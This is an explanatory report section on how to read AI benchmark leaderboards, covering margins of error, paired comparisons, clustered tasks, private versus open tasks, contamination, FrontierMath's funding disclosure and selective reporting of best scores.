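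Score differences that seem to come from the harness can be due to chance. In *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, a model's best and worst scores across five harnesses typically differed by 8.6 points, but the best and worst of five runs in a single harness would also differ somewhat. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this chance variation by rerunning the same model in the same harness. On hard coding tasks, a rerun typically changed the result of 13% of the tasks, the same share as switching harnesses.

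They also found large effects for some pairings of harness and model. With one model, the OpenCode harness scored eight to nine points lower than the others, at least partly because it didn't let the model continue replies that had hit the length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points higher than one rival. There is less evidence on professional work, but in *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a change of harness shifted eight models' scores by only 1.2 points on average.

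Even settings within one harness can make scores hard to compare. Mercor's dataset page lists a default limit of 250 steps for the APEX-Agents 1.1 agent, while Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* page on the Harbor site lists 100 and says this matches the leaderboard. Anyone who repeats the test with the wrong limit may get a different score from the same model.

The top five entries on the current leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam are within about four points of one another and use four different harnesses, so their order is weak evidence of which model is best. The ranking is more useful to a buyer who would use the same combinations of model and harness.

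## How many tasks a score needs

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the work it represents, and another set of equally good tasks would give a somewhat different score. With MMLU's 15,908 questions, the difference would usually be less than a point. Many professional benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so a lead of three or four points can be due to chance.

Professional benchmarks are small mainly because expert time is expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed. The set cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per contract. APEX-Agents needed 256 experts for its 480 tasks. Testing is also expensive. GDPval's human graders spend about a year of working time grading each model on only 220 tasks.

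### From a score to a margin of error

The standard error estimates how far an average score would typically move if the makers drew a new set of similar tasks. It is the standard deviation of the task scores (s), a measure of how widely they spread, divided by the square root of the number of tasks (n):

SE = s / √n

If each task is scored pass or fail, and the model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, and the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus that margin. If the makers repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true average on tasks of that kind.

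Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons on GDPval's 220 open tasks. The standard error is √(0.476 × 0.524 / 220), or 3.4 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 6.6 points and an interval from 41.0% to 54.2%. Because the interval includes 50%, we can't tell from this result whether the model's true rate is above or below 50%.

The real margin may be smaller, because 6.6 points assumes a single win or loss per task. GDPval has nine comparisons per task, and a model that wins five of them scores 0.56 on that task instead of 0 or 1, which reduces the spread. Treating all 1,980 comparisons as separate tasks would give a margin of 2.2 points, but that is too small, because a model will win most of the nine comparisons on a task that happens to suit it. The true margin is somewhere between 2.2 and 6.6 points.

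The table gives the margin for a score of 50%, where it is widest, with one pass or fail per task:

| Test | Tasks | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 15,908 | 0.8 points |
| GDPval, full set | 1,320 | 2.7 points |
| APEX-1 | 400 | 4.9 points |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 240 | 6.3 points |
| GDPval, open subset | 220 | 6.6 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 7.0 points |
| One occupation in GDPval's open subset | 5 | 44 points |

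Some academic tests, such as GPQA Diamond, are also small. The widest likely margin of error on a score, in percentage points, is roughly 100 divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

Mercor publishes narrower margins of error for the top models, about 2 points on APEX-1 and 4.3 on APEX-Agents. APEX-1 gives partial credit, so its task scores vary less than pass-or-fail scores would. Both top models also score above 80%, where margins are narrower than at 50%.

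Halving a score's margin of error takes four times as many tasks, and doubling the tasks narrows it by about 29%. When Mercor doubled APEX from 200 tasks to 400, Foody and colleagues explained that a larger set would let them evaluate the leading models more consistently. The narrower margin was useful because only two points separated the models ranked second to seventh in the first version.

### Five tasks from one occupation

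With a margin of 44 points, a model with a 47.6% win rate on one occupation's five tasks could have a true win rate anywhere from 4% to 91%. The formula also fails with so few tasks. It gives an interval from −3% to 83% for a model that wins two of the five, and a margin of zero for a model that wins all five, as if that result were certain.

Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated results with known true values. Even with 100 tasks, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval is 12% to 77% for two wins out of five and 57% to 100% for five out of five. These intervals are sounder but still too wide to support a claim about the occupation.

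A table of results for all 44 occupations can also mislead. Suppose a model had an even chance of winning each task. By luck alone, it would win all five tasks in one or two occupations and none in one or two others. A reader who looked only at these extremes might wrongly conclude that the model had mastered one profession and was useless in another.

The full GDPval set has about 30 tasks per occupation, which leaves a margin of error of up to 18 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points for every occupation would take about 384 tasks each, or nearly 17,000 in total. At the full set's average of 8.6 hours per task, professionals would need about 145,000 hours to complete every task once.

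### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Two models that attempt the same tasks tend to find the same ones hard. If a set happens to contain many difficult tasks, both scores fall and the gap between them changes less. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference on each task first and then averaging the differences. Its standard error is

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

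where r is the correlation between the two models' task scores. If r is zero, pairing gains nothing.

On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 led GPT-5 by 8.6 points. If the two scores are uncorrelated, the margin of error on that lead is up to 9.2 points, so the lead could be chance. If their correlation is 0.5, the margin falls to 6.5 points and the lead looks real. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible because both models were compared with the same professional's deliverable on each task. On the first version of APEX, Bencheck and colleagues found correlations between 0.39 and 0.93 for different pairs of models.

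Pairing also explains why two models can differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap. When APEX-Agents launched, Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0% (interval 20.7% to 27.3%) and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 18.4% (interval 15.5% to 21.3%). The difference was clearly significant in a paired test by Vidgen and colleagues, but the one-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 was not.

### Tasks, runs and graders

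A score also changes when the same model attempts the same tasks again. In the first version of APEX, the highest and lowest scores from three runs of the same prompt differed by 11.9 points on average. In the expanded version, the standard deviation of scores over eight runs of a task averaged 9.05 points.

Most of these swings cancel out across 400 tasks. Mercor now averages four runs on APEX-1, where scores have a 2-point margin of error. If today's models vary as much from run to run, this variation accounts for only about 5% of the variance behind that margin. Unlimited runs would narrow the margin to about 1.95 points, while doubling the number of tasks would narrow it to 1.4.

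Repeated runs help more when each task passes or fails, because a model that solves a task half the time scores either 0 or 1 on any one attempt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a given gap between two models:

n = 7.85 × (D + R/K) / g²

where:

- D is how much the models' true difference varies from task to task
- R is the variance from repeated runs of the two models together
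- K is the number of runs per task
- g is the gap to detect, so 0.03 for three points

The number 7.85 comes from wanting to detect a real gap 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Only R shrinks with more runs. Suppose tasks range evenly from impossible to certain for each model, and the correlation between the models is 0.5. Then D is 1/12, R is 1/3, and a three-point gap requires:

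| Runs per task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,630 |
| 4 | about 1,450 |
| 10 | about 1,020 |
| Unlimited | about 730 |

Miller calculates that a test with no variation between runs needs 969 questions, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The calculation uses 1/9 for D, but its stated assumptions give 1/12. With either value, a few hundred tasks are too few to detect a three-point gap reliably under these assumptions. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, gaps below about 5.7 points would be hard to detect even with unlimited runs.

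Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, is more optimistic about repeated runs. On many mathematics and programming tests, the gap between similar models' true abilities varied so little from question to question that most of the noise in a paired comparison came from variation between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be told apart in an unpaired comparison with one run each. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. These results may not hold for professional tasks, because Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers.

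Averaging runs can also hide inconsistency, which matters to a user who normally gets one attempt. On APEX-Agents 1.1, GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the top models, yet it solved only 56.3% of tasks in every one of its four runs. Bennett and colleagues found that a model would sometimes search the firm's messages for instructions in one run but not in the next.

Graders also add variation to scores, and the confidence interval does not show whether they are consistently biased. Grader errors alone lead Vidgen and colleagues to advise caution about gaps below one point on APEX-Agents.

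### Tasks that share files

The formula for the standard error assumes that tasks are independent. APEX-Agents 1.1 has 240 tasks in only 31 simulated workplaces, and an agent that misreads one valuation model may fail several tasks that depend on it. Survey statisticians correct for this with

effective number of tasks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks per workplace, and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same workplace. The tasks from one workplace count as m independent tasks if ρ is 0, and as a single task if ρ is 1.

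*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this correlation on two academic tests. It was 0.74 between school mathematics problems made from the same template with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of a score on 100 such problems was 2.7 points when each had its own template, but 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. The correlation between programming tasks from the same software project was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave a score only about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random.

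Vidgen and colleagues calculated their intervals for APEX-Agents by resampling tasks rather than workplaces, which ignores the problem. If Mercor still uses this method, the leader's 4.3-point margin is too narrow:

| Correlation within a workplace | Effective number of tasks | Corrected margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 4.3 points |
| 0.04 | about 190 | 4.8 points |
| 0.2 | about 100 | 6.6 points |
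| 0.74 | about 40 | 10.5 points |

The true correlation is probably closer to that of the programming tasks, because tasks in one workplace require different work. The correlation affects results by job more, since the 80 banking tasks come from only eight workplaces.

### Reading a leaderboard

Leaderboards seldom publish paired comparisons. But according to Wang, when two models are tested on the same tasks, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is usually about as wide as the margin for one model's score. So a gap smaller than the published margin should count as a tie.

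In Vidgen and colleagues' launch results for eight models, this rule leads to the same conclusion as their paired tests for 25 of the 28 pairs. For the other three, the gap was barely larger than the margin, and the paired test found no significant difference. It is therefore safer to require a gap clearly larger than the margin.

| Benchmark | Models | Gap | Leader's margin | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
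| APEX-1 | Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 2.0 | Tie |
| APEX-1 | Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 4.2 | 2.0 | Argon is probably better |
| APEX-Agents | Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 | Too close to call |
| APEX-Agents | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 6.2 | 4.3 | Carbon is probably better |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 | Too close to call |

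Comparing many models raises the risk of finding differences that are only chance. Ten models make 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would look different at the usual 5% threshold. Bencheck and colleagues used a stricter threshold for this reason, and 35 of the 45 pairs on the expanded APEX still differed significantly.

Results for a single job or occupation need their own margins. APEX-1 has 100 tasks per job, so the margin for one job is roughly twice the overall margin, or about 4 points. Chance could explain the rise of less than two points in the best legal score over a year, but not the 23-point rise in consulting. An older Mercor leaderboard for APEX-Agents shows the top three models in law within 1.4 points of each other and gives no margins, so a law firm has little reason to rely on their order. Occupation scores based on five tasks are too imprecise to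 be useful.

A published margin of error can also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Mercor lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 48.3%, plus or minus 1.4 points, on an engineering benchmark with only 85 tasks. For a margin that small to include this uncertainty, the model would have to score close to 48% on nearly every task. The margin more likely reflects only the variation between runs.

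A company that tests models on the same 60 reports it produces every month only has to allow for variation between runs and graders, because it cares about those reports and not a wider population of tasks. For everyone else, a score's confidence interval applies to further tasks that the same makers would write and select in the same way. It doesn't correct for a set that contains only unusually hard tasks.

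Miller and Wang both want developers to publish enough for others to judge a gap. For a professional benchmark, that means:

- the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, and how many workplaces or sets of files the tasks share
- a 95% interval for each score, with a note on whether it covers the choice of tasks, repeated runs or both
- the difference between each pair of models, with its own paired interval
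- the score for every task and run, which a developer can release under task numbers without revealing the tasks
- a margin and a task count beside every result for a single occupation

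## What outsiders can check when tasks are private

Outsiders who have a score for every task and run can recalculate a margin of error, but they need the tasks themselves to tell whether the tasks were realistic and the rubrics correct. Most makers of professional benchmarks release less than Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who published everything for the 100 office tasks in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, including the input files, the rubrics and the grading code.

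### What each benchmark publishes

| Benchmark | Open tasks | Published with them | How outsiders can grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | All 5,000 | Conversations, rubrics, physicians' verdicts | OpenAI's grading prompt |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | All 100 | Requests, files, rubrics | Grading code |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | All 240, for anyone who shares contact details | Requests, files, rubrics, expert deliverables | A grader supplied with each task |
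| ProfBench | 40 of 80 | Requests, rubrics, three models' reports, over 3,000 expert verdicts | Grading code and a downloadable grader |
| GDPval, at launch in 2025 | 220 of 1,320 | Requests, reference files | An online service run by OpenAI |
| APEX-1, November 2025 | None of the 400 scored tasks, but 100 separate examples | Requests, files, rubrics | Grading code |
| BigLaw Bench | A sample | Requests, rubrics | The rubrics alone |

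GDPval's launch release did not include the professionals' deliverables. Outsiders could give the 220 tasks to a new model, but they needed OpenAI's grading service to compare its work with a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues say the service did not cover every task. OpenAI has since made at least some rubrics public, including the one for the federal grant task that Hua and colleagues criticised.

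Few releases include the models' outputs. ProfBench's does, so anyone can run a different grader on the same reports and compare its verdicts with the experts'. Without the outputs, a reader who doubts a score has to pay for a new run, which may produce different results.

### What secrecy protects

Benchmark makers keep tasks private mainly to prevent contamination, in which test material ends up in a model's training data. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an informal test in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. Professional tasks face the same risk once someone posts them with their answers.

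By contrast, Mercor published all 480 original APEX-Agents tasks in January 2026, along with the experts' answers. Version 1.1 is a revised selection of those tasks. Mercor forbids anyone to train on the data or scrape it, but outsiders cannot check whether developers comply. Some of the rise in scores since January could therefore come from models that were trained on the tasks.

Private tasks can leak too. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the full task, and the developer may keep a copy. Truong and colleagues point out that this makes the tasks harder to keep secret than school exam questions, most of which candidates forget. Scale AI, another company that sells data and runs leaderboards, blocks models whose developers may already have obtained its prompts this way.

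Most of these benchmarks contain no client files, so client confidentiality is a weaker reason for keeping tasks private than it sounds. Harvey built BigLaw Bench from publicly available documents, and Mercor barred restricted-access sources from APEX. Zhou and colleagues started from real office requests, then reconstructed the files and removed identifying details. Confidentiality matters more when the data come from real patients. Stanford's HELM project publishes nearly everything else but withholds some medical test items to protect confidentiality.

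### Faults that outsiders found in open tasks

Outsiders could find many of the faults described in earlier sections, including MMLU's wrong answer keys and the weak tests in APEX-SWE, only because the tasks were public. Anyone who compares the criteria in APEX's copyright rubric can also see that one deadline is wrong. The 400 scored APEX tasks may have similar mistakes, but only Mercor and the people it gives access can look for them.

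FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows that a mostly private test can contain errors. In the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an outside reader pointed out that the first public example made no sense as stated. The problem's author agreed that one formula was nonsense but thought that dismissing the whole problem went too far. Epoch AI corrected the error.

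The private problems took longer to correct. In June 2026, about 19 months after announcing the test, Epoch AI released a revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of what must have been 350. The errors arose because research-level problems are hard to write correctly, not because the problems were secret, and Epoch AI disclosed them itself. But until it did, nobody reading the scores could have known how many of the answers were in doubt.

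Openness also helps readers judge whether a test is realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, the human baseline is 27.79, against 17.91 for the best model. A score that low for people doing ordinary office work could mean that the tasks are hard, that the workers did them badly or that the grading code is too strict. Anyone can open the files and form a view, whereas with a private benchmark readers would have to trust the maker's explanation.

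### What the makers have to gain

Harvey sells legal software, and its own system led BigLaw Bench at launch. A company in that position can do well without cheating, because the same people may decide what a good answer looks like for both the product and the rubric, and the product will then suit the test. In Legal IT Insider's *The Gen AI LLM benchmarking war starts here*, the analyst Neil Cameron welcomed Harvey's work but said that law firms badly needed an industry-wide, "non-partisan" benchmark. He expected one to emerge only after several rivals had competed and merged. He also doubted that time entries were a sound basis for tasks, because lawyers often fill them in carelessly.

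In its launch post, Harvey described its use of public documents as a way to make the evaluation transparent, and announced plans to work with clients and Vals AI towards an industry standard. Its later Legal Agent Benchmark was much more transparent, with open tasks and outside testers.

Mercor has a different interest, since it sells training data to the developers whose models it ranks. *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*, the page for its software engineering benchmark, explains that Mercor keeps the full task set private so that nobody can train models on it. The page also advertises more than 50,000 tasks for licensing, built by the same network of experts. A developer that licenses them gets no test questions, but its model can learn how those experts phrase a request and what they put in a rubric. Truong and colleagues make this objection to Scale AI, which also supplies training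 data and runs private tests.

Mercor responds to doubts about its scores by saying that anyone can run its published scoring code on the open tasks. This lets outsiders check the scoring, but it doesn't show whether Mercor's customers gain an advantage. A list of the ranked developers that had bought similar data would help more. Surge AI is in the same position with DAYJOB.

OpenAI wrote GDPval, chose the competing models and ran the test. Its *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reported a result against its own interest, with a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.1, in first place. Patwardhan and colleagues also ran Claude through its own chat interface so that it could use Anthropic's file-creation feature, which probably helped its score. Still, OpenAI says in the same post that it successfully trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval.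 OpenAI alone has the 1,100 unpublished tasks, so no other developer can use them to tune a model.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Readers knew from the start that GDPval belonged to OpenAI, but they didn't know at first that OpenAI had any part in FrontierMath. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, and many people assumed that no AI company had access to it. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a FrontierMath score of about 25%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support.

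Early in 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems had not been told about the funding. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and were instructed not even to email one another about the problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

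Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

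Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu apologised in reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI told only some of them. Besiroglu could offer only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

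None of this shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was genuine, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test on the 50 held-back problems, which were still being prepared. Some commenters saw little harm, since OpenAI has plenty of other hard problems to train on.

The more persuasive worry is repeated testing. A company that holds the problems can run them on dozens of experimental models and keep the design choices that raise the score, which fits the finished model to the test even without training on the problems. A competitor that submits a finished model to Epoch AI gets only one score. A promise not to train on the problems doesn't prevent this kind of fitting, and holding back 50 problems only partly does, because OpenAI would receive their statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

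Disclosure has improved since then. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) carries a note that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it, so readers can now take that into account when comparing OpenAI's scores with Google's.

### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also benefit from a private test without seeing any tasks, by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous chatbot replies. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

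If several versions of a model are equally good, their scores will still differ by chance, and the highest score will usually be too high. To measure this effect on the real site, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and models from four other companies or labs ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

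LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer still gains by picking the higher of two scores that differ only by chance.

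The size of the effect is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They can't both be right, since more versions should give a larger gain. LMArena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades after release because new users keep voting and the lucky votes count for less.

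A professional benchmark with a fixed set of tasks has no new votes to correct the score. The expected gain from choosing the best of several equally good versions is roughly

gain = c × SE × √(1 − r)

where:

- c depends on the number of versions, and is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27
- SE is the standard error of one version's score
- r is the correlation between the versions' scores, since they all attempt the same tasks

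On APEX-Agents, the leader's margin of error of 4.3 points implies a standard error of 2.2. If a developer tests several versions of a model and reports only the best score, chance alone raises that score. If the errors in the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the average gain is 0.9 points for the best of two versions, 2.4 for the best of ten and about 3.1 for the best of 27. For comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 4 Argon by 1.8 points. The correlation between versions of one model is probably higher than 0.5, and at 0.8 the best of ten would gain 1.5 points. The published confidence interval would not show whether a score includes such a gain.

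The Arena dispute shows why readers need to know how many versions a developer tried, though it isn't evidence that developers do the same on professional benchmarks. Part of the gain from testing several versions is legitimate, as LMArena argues, because versions differ in quality and testing helps a developer release the best one.

Leaderboard owners also choose which scores to publish. Bennett and colleagues report that when models began to hedge their answers on APEX-Agents, Mercor removed those models' scores or never published them. Mercor had a good reason, but a reader of the leaderboard at the time would have seen only that some models were missing.

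Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. The model won 23.5% of comparisons on a related test when trained on no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that the related test is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a language model, so the result is weak evidence about the Arena itself. But professional benchmarks usually use a fixed set graded by a model. The experiment supports the concern about Mercor's and Surge AI's customers, because practice on similar material raised the score without making the model generally better.

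### Remedies and their limits

Open examples are useful only if they resemble the private tasks. Mercor describes the 50 open tasks of APEX-SWE as coming from the same distribution as the full 200. The 100 open examples for APEX are noticeably different from the scored set, as the figures from Bencheck and colleagues show:

| | 400 private tasks | 100 open examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of source files | 3.7 | 1.8 |
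| Average number of criteria | 14.8 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.1% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.3% | 45.4% |

Most models scored lower on the open examples than on the private tasks, even though the open examples look simpler. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so the open examples give a reasonable idea of which models are better, but they don't reliably predict a model's score on the private tasks.

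A gap between a model's scores on public tasks and on new private ones can come entirely from the choice of tasks, so the popular contamination test that compares these scores can mislead. Mercor released the APEX examples together with these results, so models could not have learned them from the release, yet scores on the two sets still differed by up to 11.9 points.

Mercor has since extended GDPval with new tasks of its own, and Mercor lists both scores:

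| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extended version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

All five models may have fallen simply because the new tasks are harder. It is more interesting that they fell by different amounts, which moved Fable 5 from last to first. Perhaps the other models had learned more from the public tasks, or perhaps Fable 5 is better at whatever the new tasks require. Mercor's similar comparison for SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults, is a reason not to single out any model, since Fable 5 fell by 17.2 points there and Opus 5 by only 11.5. Mercor also sells private tasks, so it benefits when public ones seem unreliable.

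Independent runs guard against developers reporting their own results selectively, but the new tester often changes the test. When Mercor runs GDPval, it leaves out seven tasks that involve video or archive files and uses a Gemini model as the judge instead of human experts. For HealthBench Professional, Mercor takes four samples per task where OpenAI took eight, and it uses OpenAI's public grading prompt rather than OpenAI's internal one. If the two scores differ, a reader can't tell whether the original was wrong. An independent run also repeats any mistakes in the rubrics.

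An outside auditor has to see private tasks to find those mistakes in them. Truong and colleagues suggest two existing testing programs as models for this. The US standards agency NIST tests face recognition software from any company that submits it, using secret images, and publishes detailed reports on the errors. The College Board keeps current SAT questions secret, but it publishes what the exam is meant to measure and how well scores predict college grades, and outside specialists review the exam.

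They propose that AI benchmarks likewise have a public design and private content. The private content would include the answer keys and even the rule for combining results into a score. Hiding that rule would go too far for professional benchmarks, because readers need to know whether a score of 80% means that a model met 80% of the criteria or passed 80% of the tasks. Hiding the rubrics is reasonable if someone independent checks them.

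Such an audit can be small. If 5% of the tasks were faulty, an auditor who checked 60 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, so an auditor who finds none can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are faulty. Deciding who should pay is harder, because an auditor hired by the benchmark's maker may be lenient in the hope of being hired again. NIST has less reason to be lenient because it has no product to sell.

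Makers can also publish tasks when they retire them. Outsiders could then check the old rubrics and see what kind of work the score covered, and new private tasks would replace any that had leaked. But these checks come late, and replacing tasks is expensive and makes scores from different years harder to compare. Epoch AI kept the first version of FrontierMath available beside the corrected one, which at least lets readers see which results belong to which version.

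Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards prevent selective reporting by permanently publishing every score, including those of private versions, and by limiting how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena agreed to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks could do the equivalent by listing the number of versions tested beside each score.

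### Questions to put to a private score

- Can I read any of the tasks, and did the maker draw them from the same pool as the private ones?
- Who paid for the tasks, who owns them, and which developers have seen the requests or the answers?
- Does the tester sell a product that appears in the ranking, or training data to the companies in it?
- Did any developer use the benchmark to choose between designs while building its model?
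- How many versions of the model took the test, and where are the other scores?
- Has the owner removed or withheld any results, and for what reason?
- Who outside the company has read the rubrics, how many did they check, and how many were wrong?
- Has anyone else repeated the result with the same tasks, grader and software?
- Does the model keep its rank on the open tasks?

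## Whether professional and academic tests rank models differently

Professional and academic tests mostly rank models in the same order when the models differ widely in strength. Among the best few models, the order often differs between the two kinds of test, and it can also differ between two professional benchmarks. These differences matter because a professional benchmark costs far more to build and run, which is hard to justify if it gives the same ranking as an academic test.

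### Claude Opus 4.1 on GDPval and APEX

In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first of the seven models on GDPval but only twelfth of 23 on the first version of APEX, where GPT-5 led, according to Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*. The longer list of models doesn't explain the drop. All seven GDPval models also took APEX, and Opus 4.1 came sixth among them, ahead of only GPT-4o. Five of the seven show where the two rankings differ:

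| Model | GDPval, wins and ties | APEX, criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 64.2% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 59.9% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 35.9% |

The four OpenAI models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and only Claude's position differs. The most likely reason is that GDPval tasks often require slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, while APEX tasks require only text. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude did best on every file type in GDPval except plain text, where GPT-5 led. GPT-5 also ranks above Claude on APEX.

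Differences in grading probably widened the gap, since GDPval's experts could reward good design, while APEX's rubrics mostly reward completeness. GPT-5's lead over Opus 4.1 on APEX was 4.5 points in banking, where rubrics averaged 20 criteria, and 12.2 points in medicine, where they averaged 36. However, four jobs are too few to establish that longer rubrics go with larger leads, and consulting had longer rubrics than law but a smaller lead.

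The two benchmarks also ran models in different settings. On GDPval, Claude had Anthropic's file-creation feature and OpenAI's models had web search and code tools, while on APEX every model received the sources in its prompt.

Bias in APEX's automated graders is a less likely cause. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three graders, was the strictest and gave its own answers 50.8%, while the other two gave them 59.4% and 54.2%. Experts agreed with the panel on 89% of verdicts, but they checked only answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so bias against Claude remains possible.

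Scores on APEX track scores on academic tests more closely than its subject matter suggests. Fennelly and colleagues compared APEX scores with published scores on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MMMU, a test of questions with images. The average correlation was 0.79. The same calculation for each of the four academic tests gave between 0.58 and 0.84, so APEX correlates with them about as strongly as they correlate with one another. Each comparison used 12 to 22 models.

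### One number behind many scores

Pupils who do well in physics also tend to do well in history. If one number per pupil, such as an average mark, predicts most of the marks in every subject, statisticians say the marks share a common factor. The factor summarises the pattern but doesn't explain its cause.

Language models show the same pattern. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models in the same order and −1 if they rank them in reverse order. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

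Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single weighted sum of benchmark scores, in which GPQA Diamond has the largest weight, captures about half of the variation between models. Only one pattern stood out in the remaining half, and it was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on this pattern were unusually good at operating software as agents and unusually weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 was at the opposite end. This fits the different results of Claude models and GPT-5 on GDPval, where the work often involves making files with software.

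Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single scale to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assume that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where:

- C is the model's capability
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale
- a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and Claude Opus 4 has 2.26. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.26 and a slope of 3, Opus 4 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 76%.

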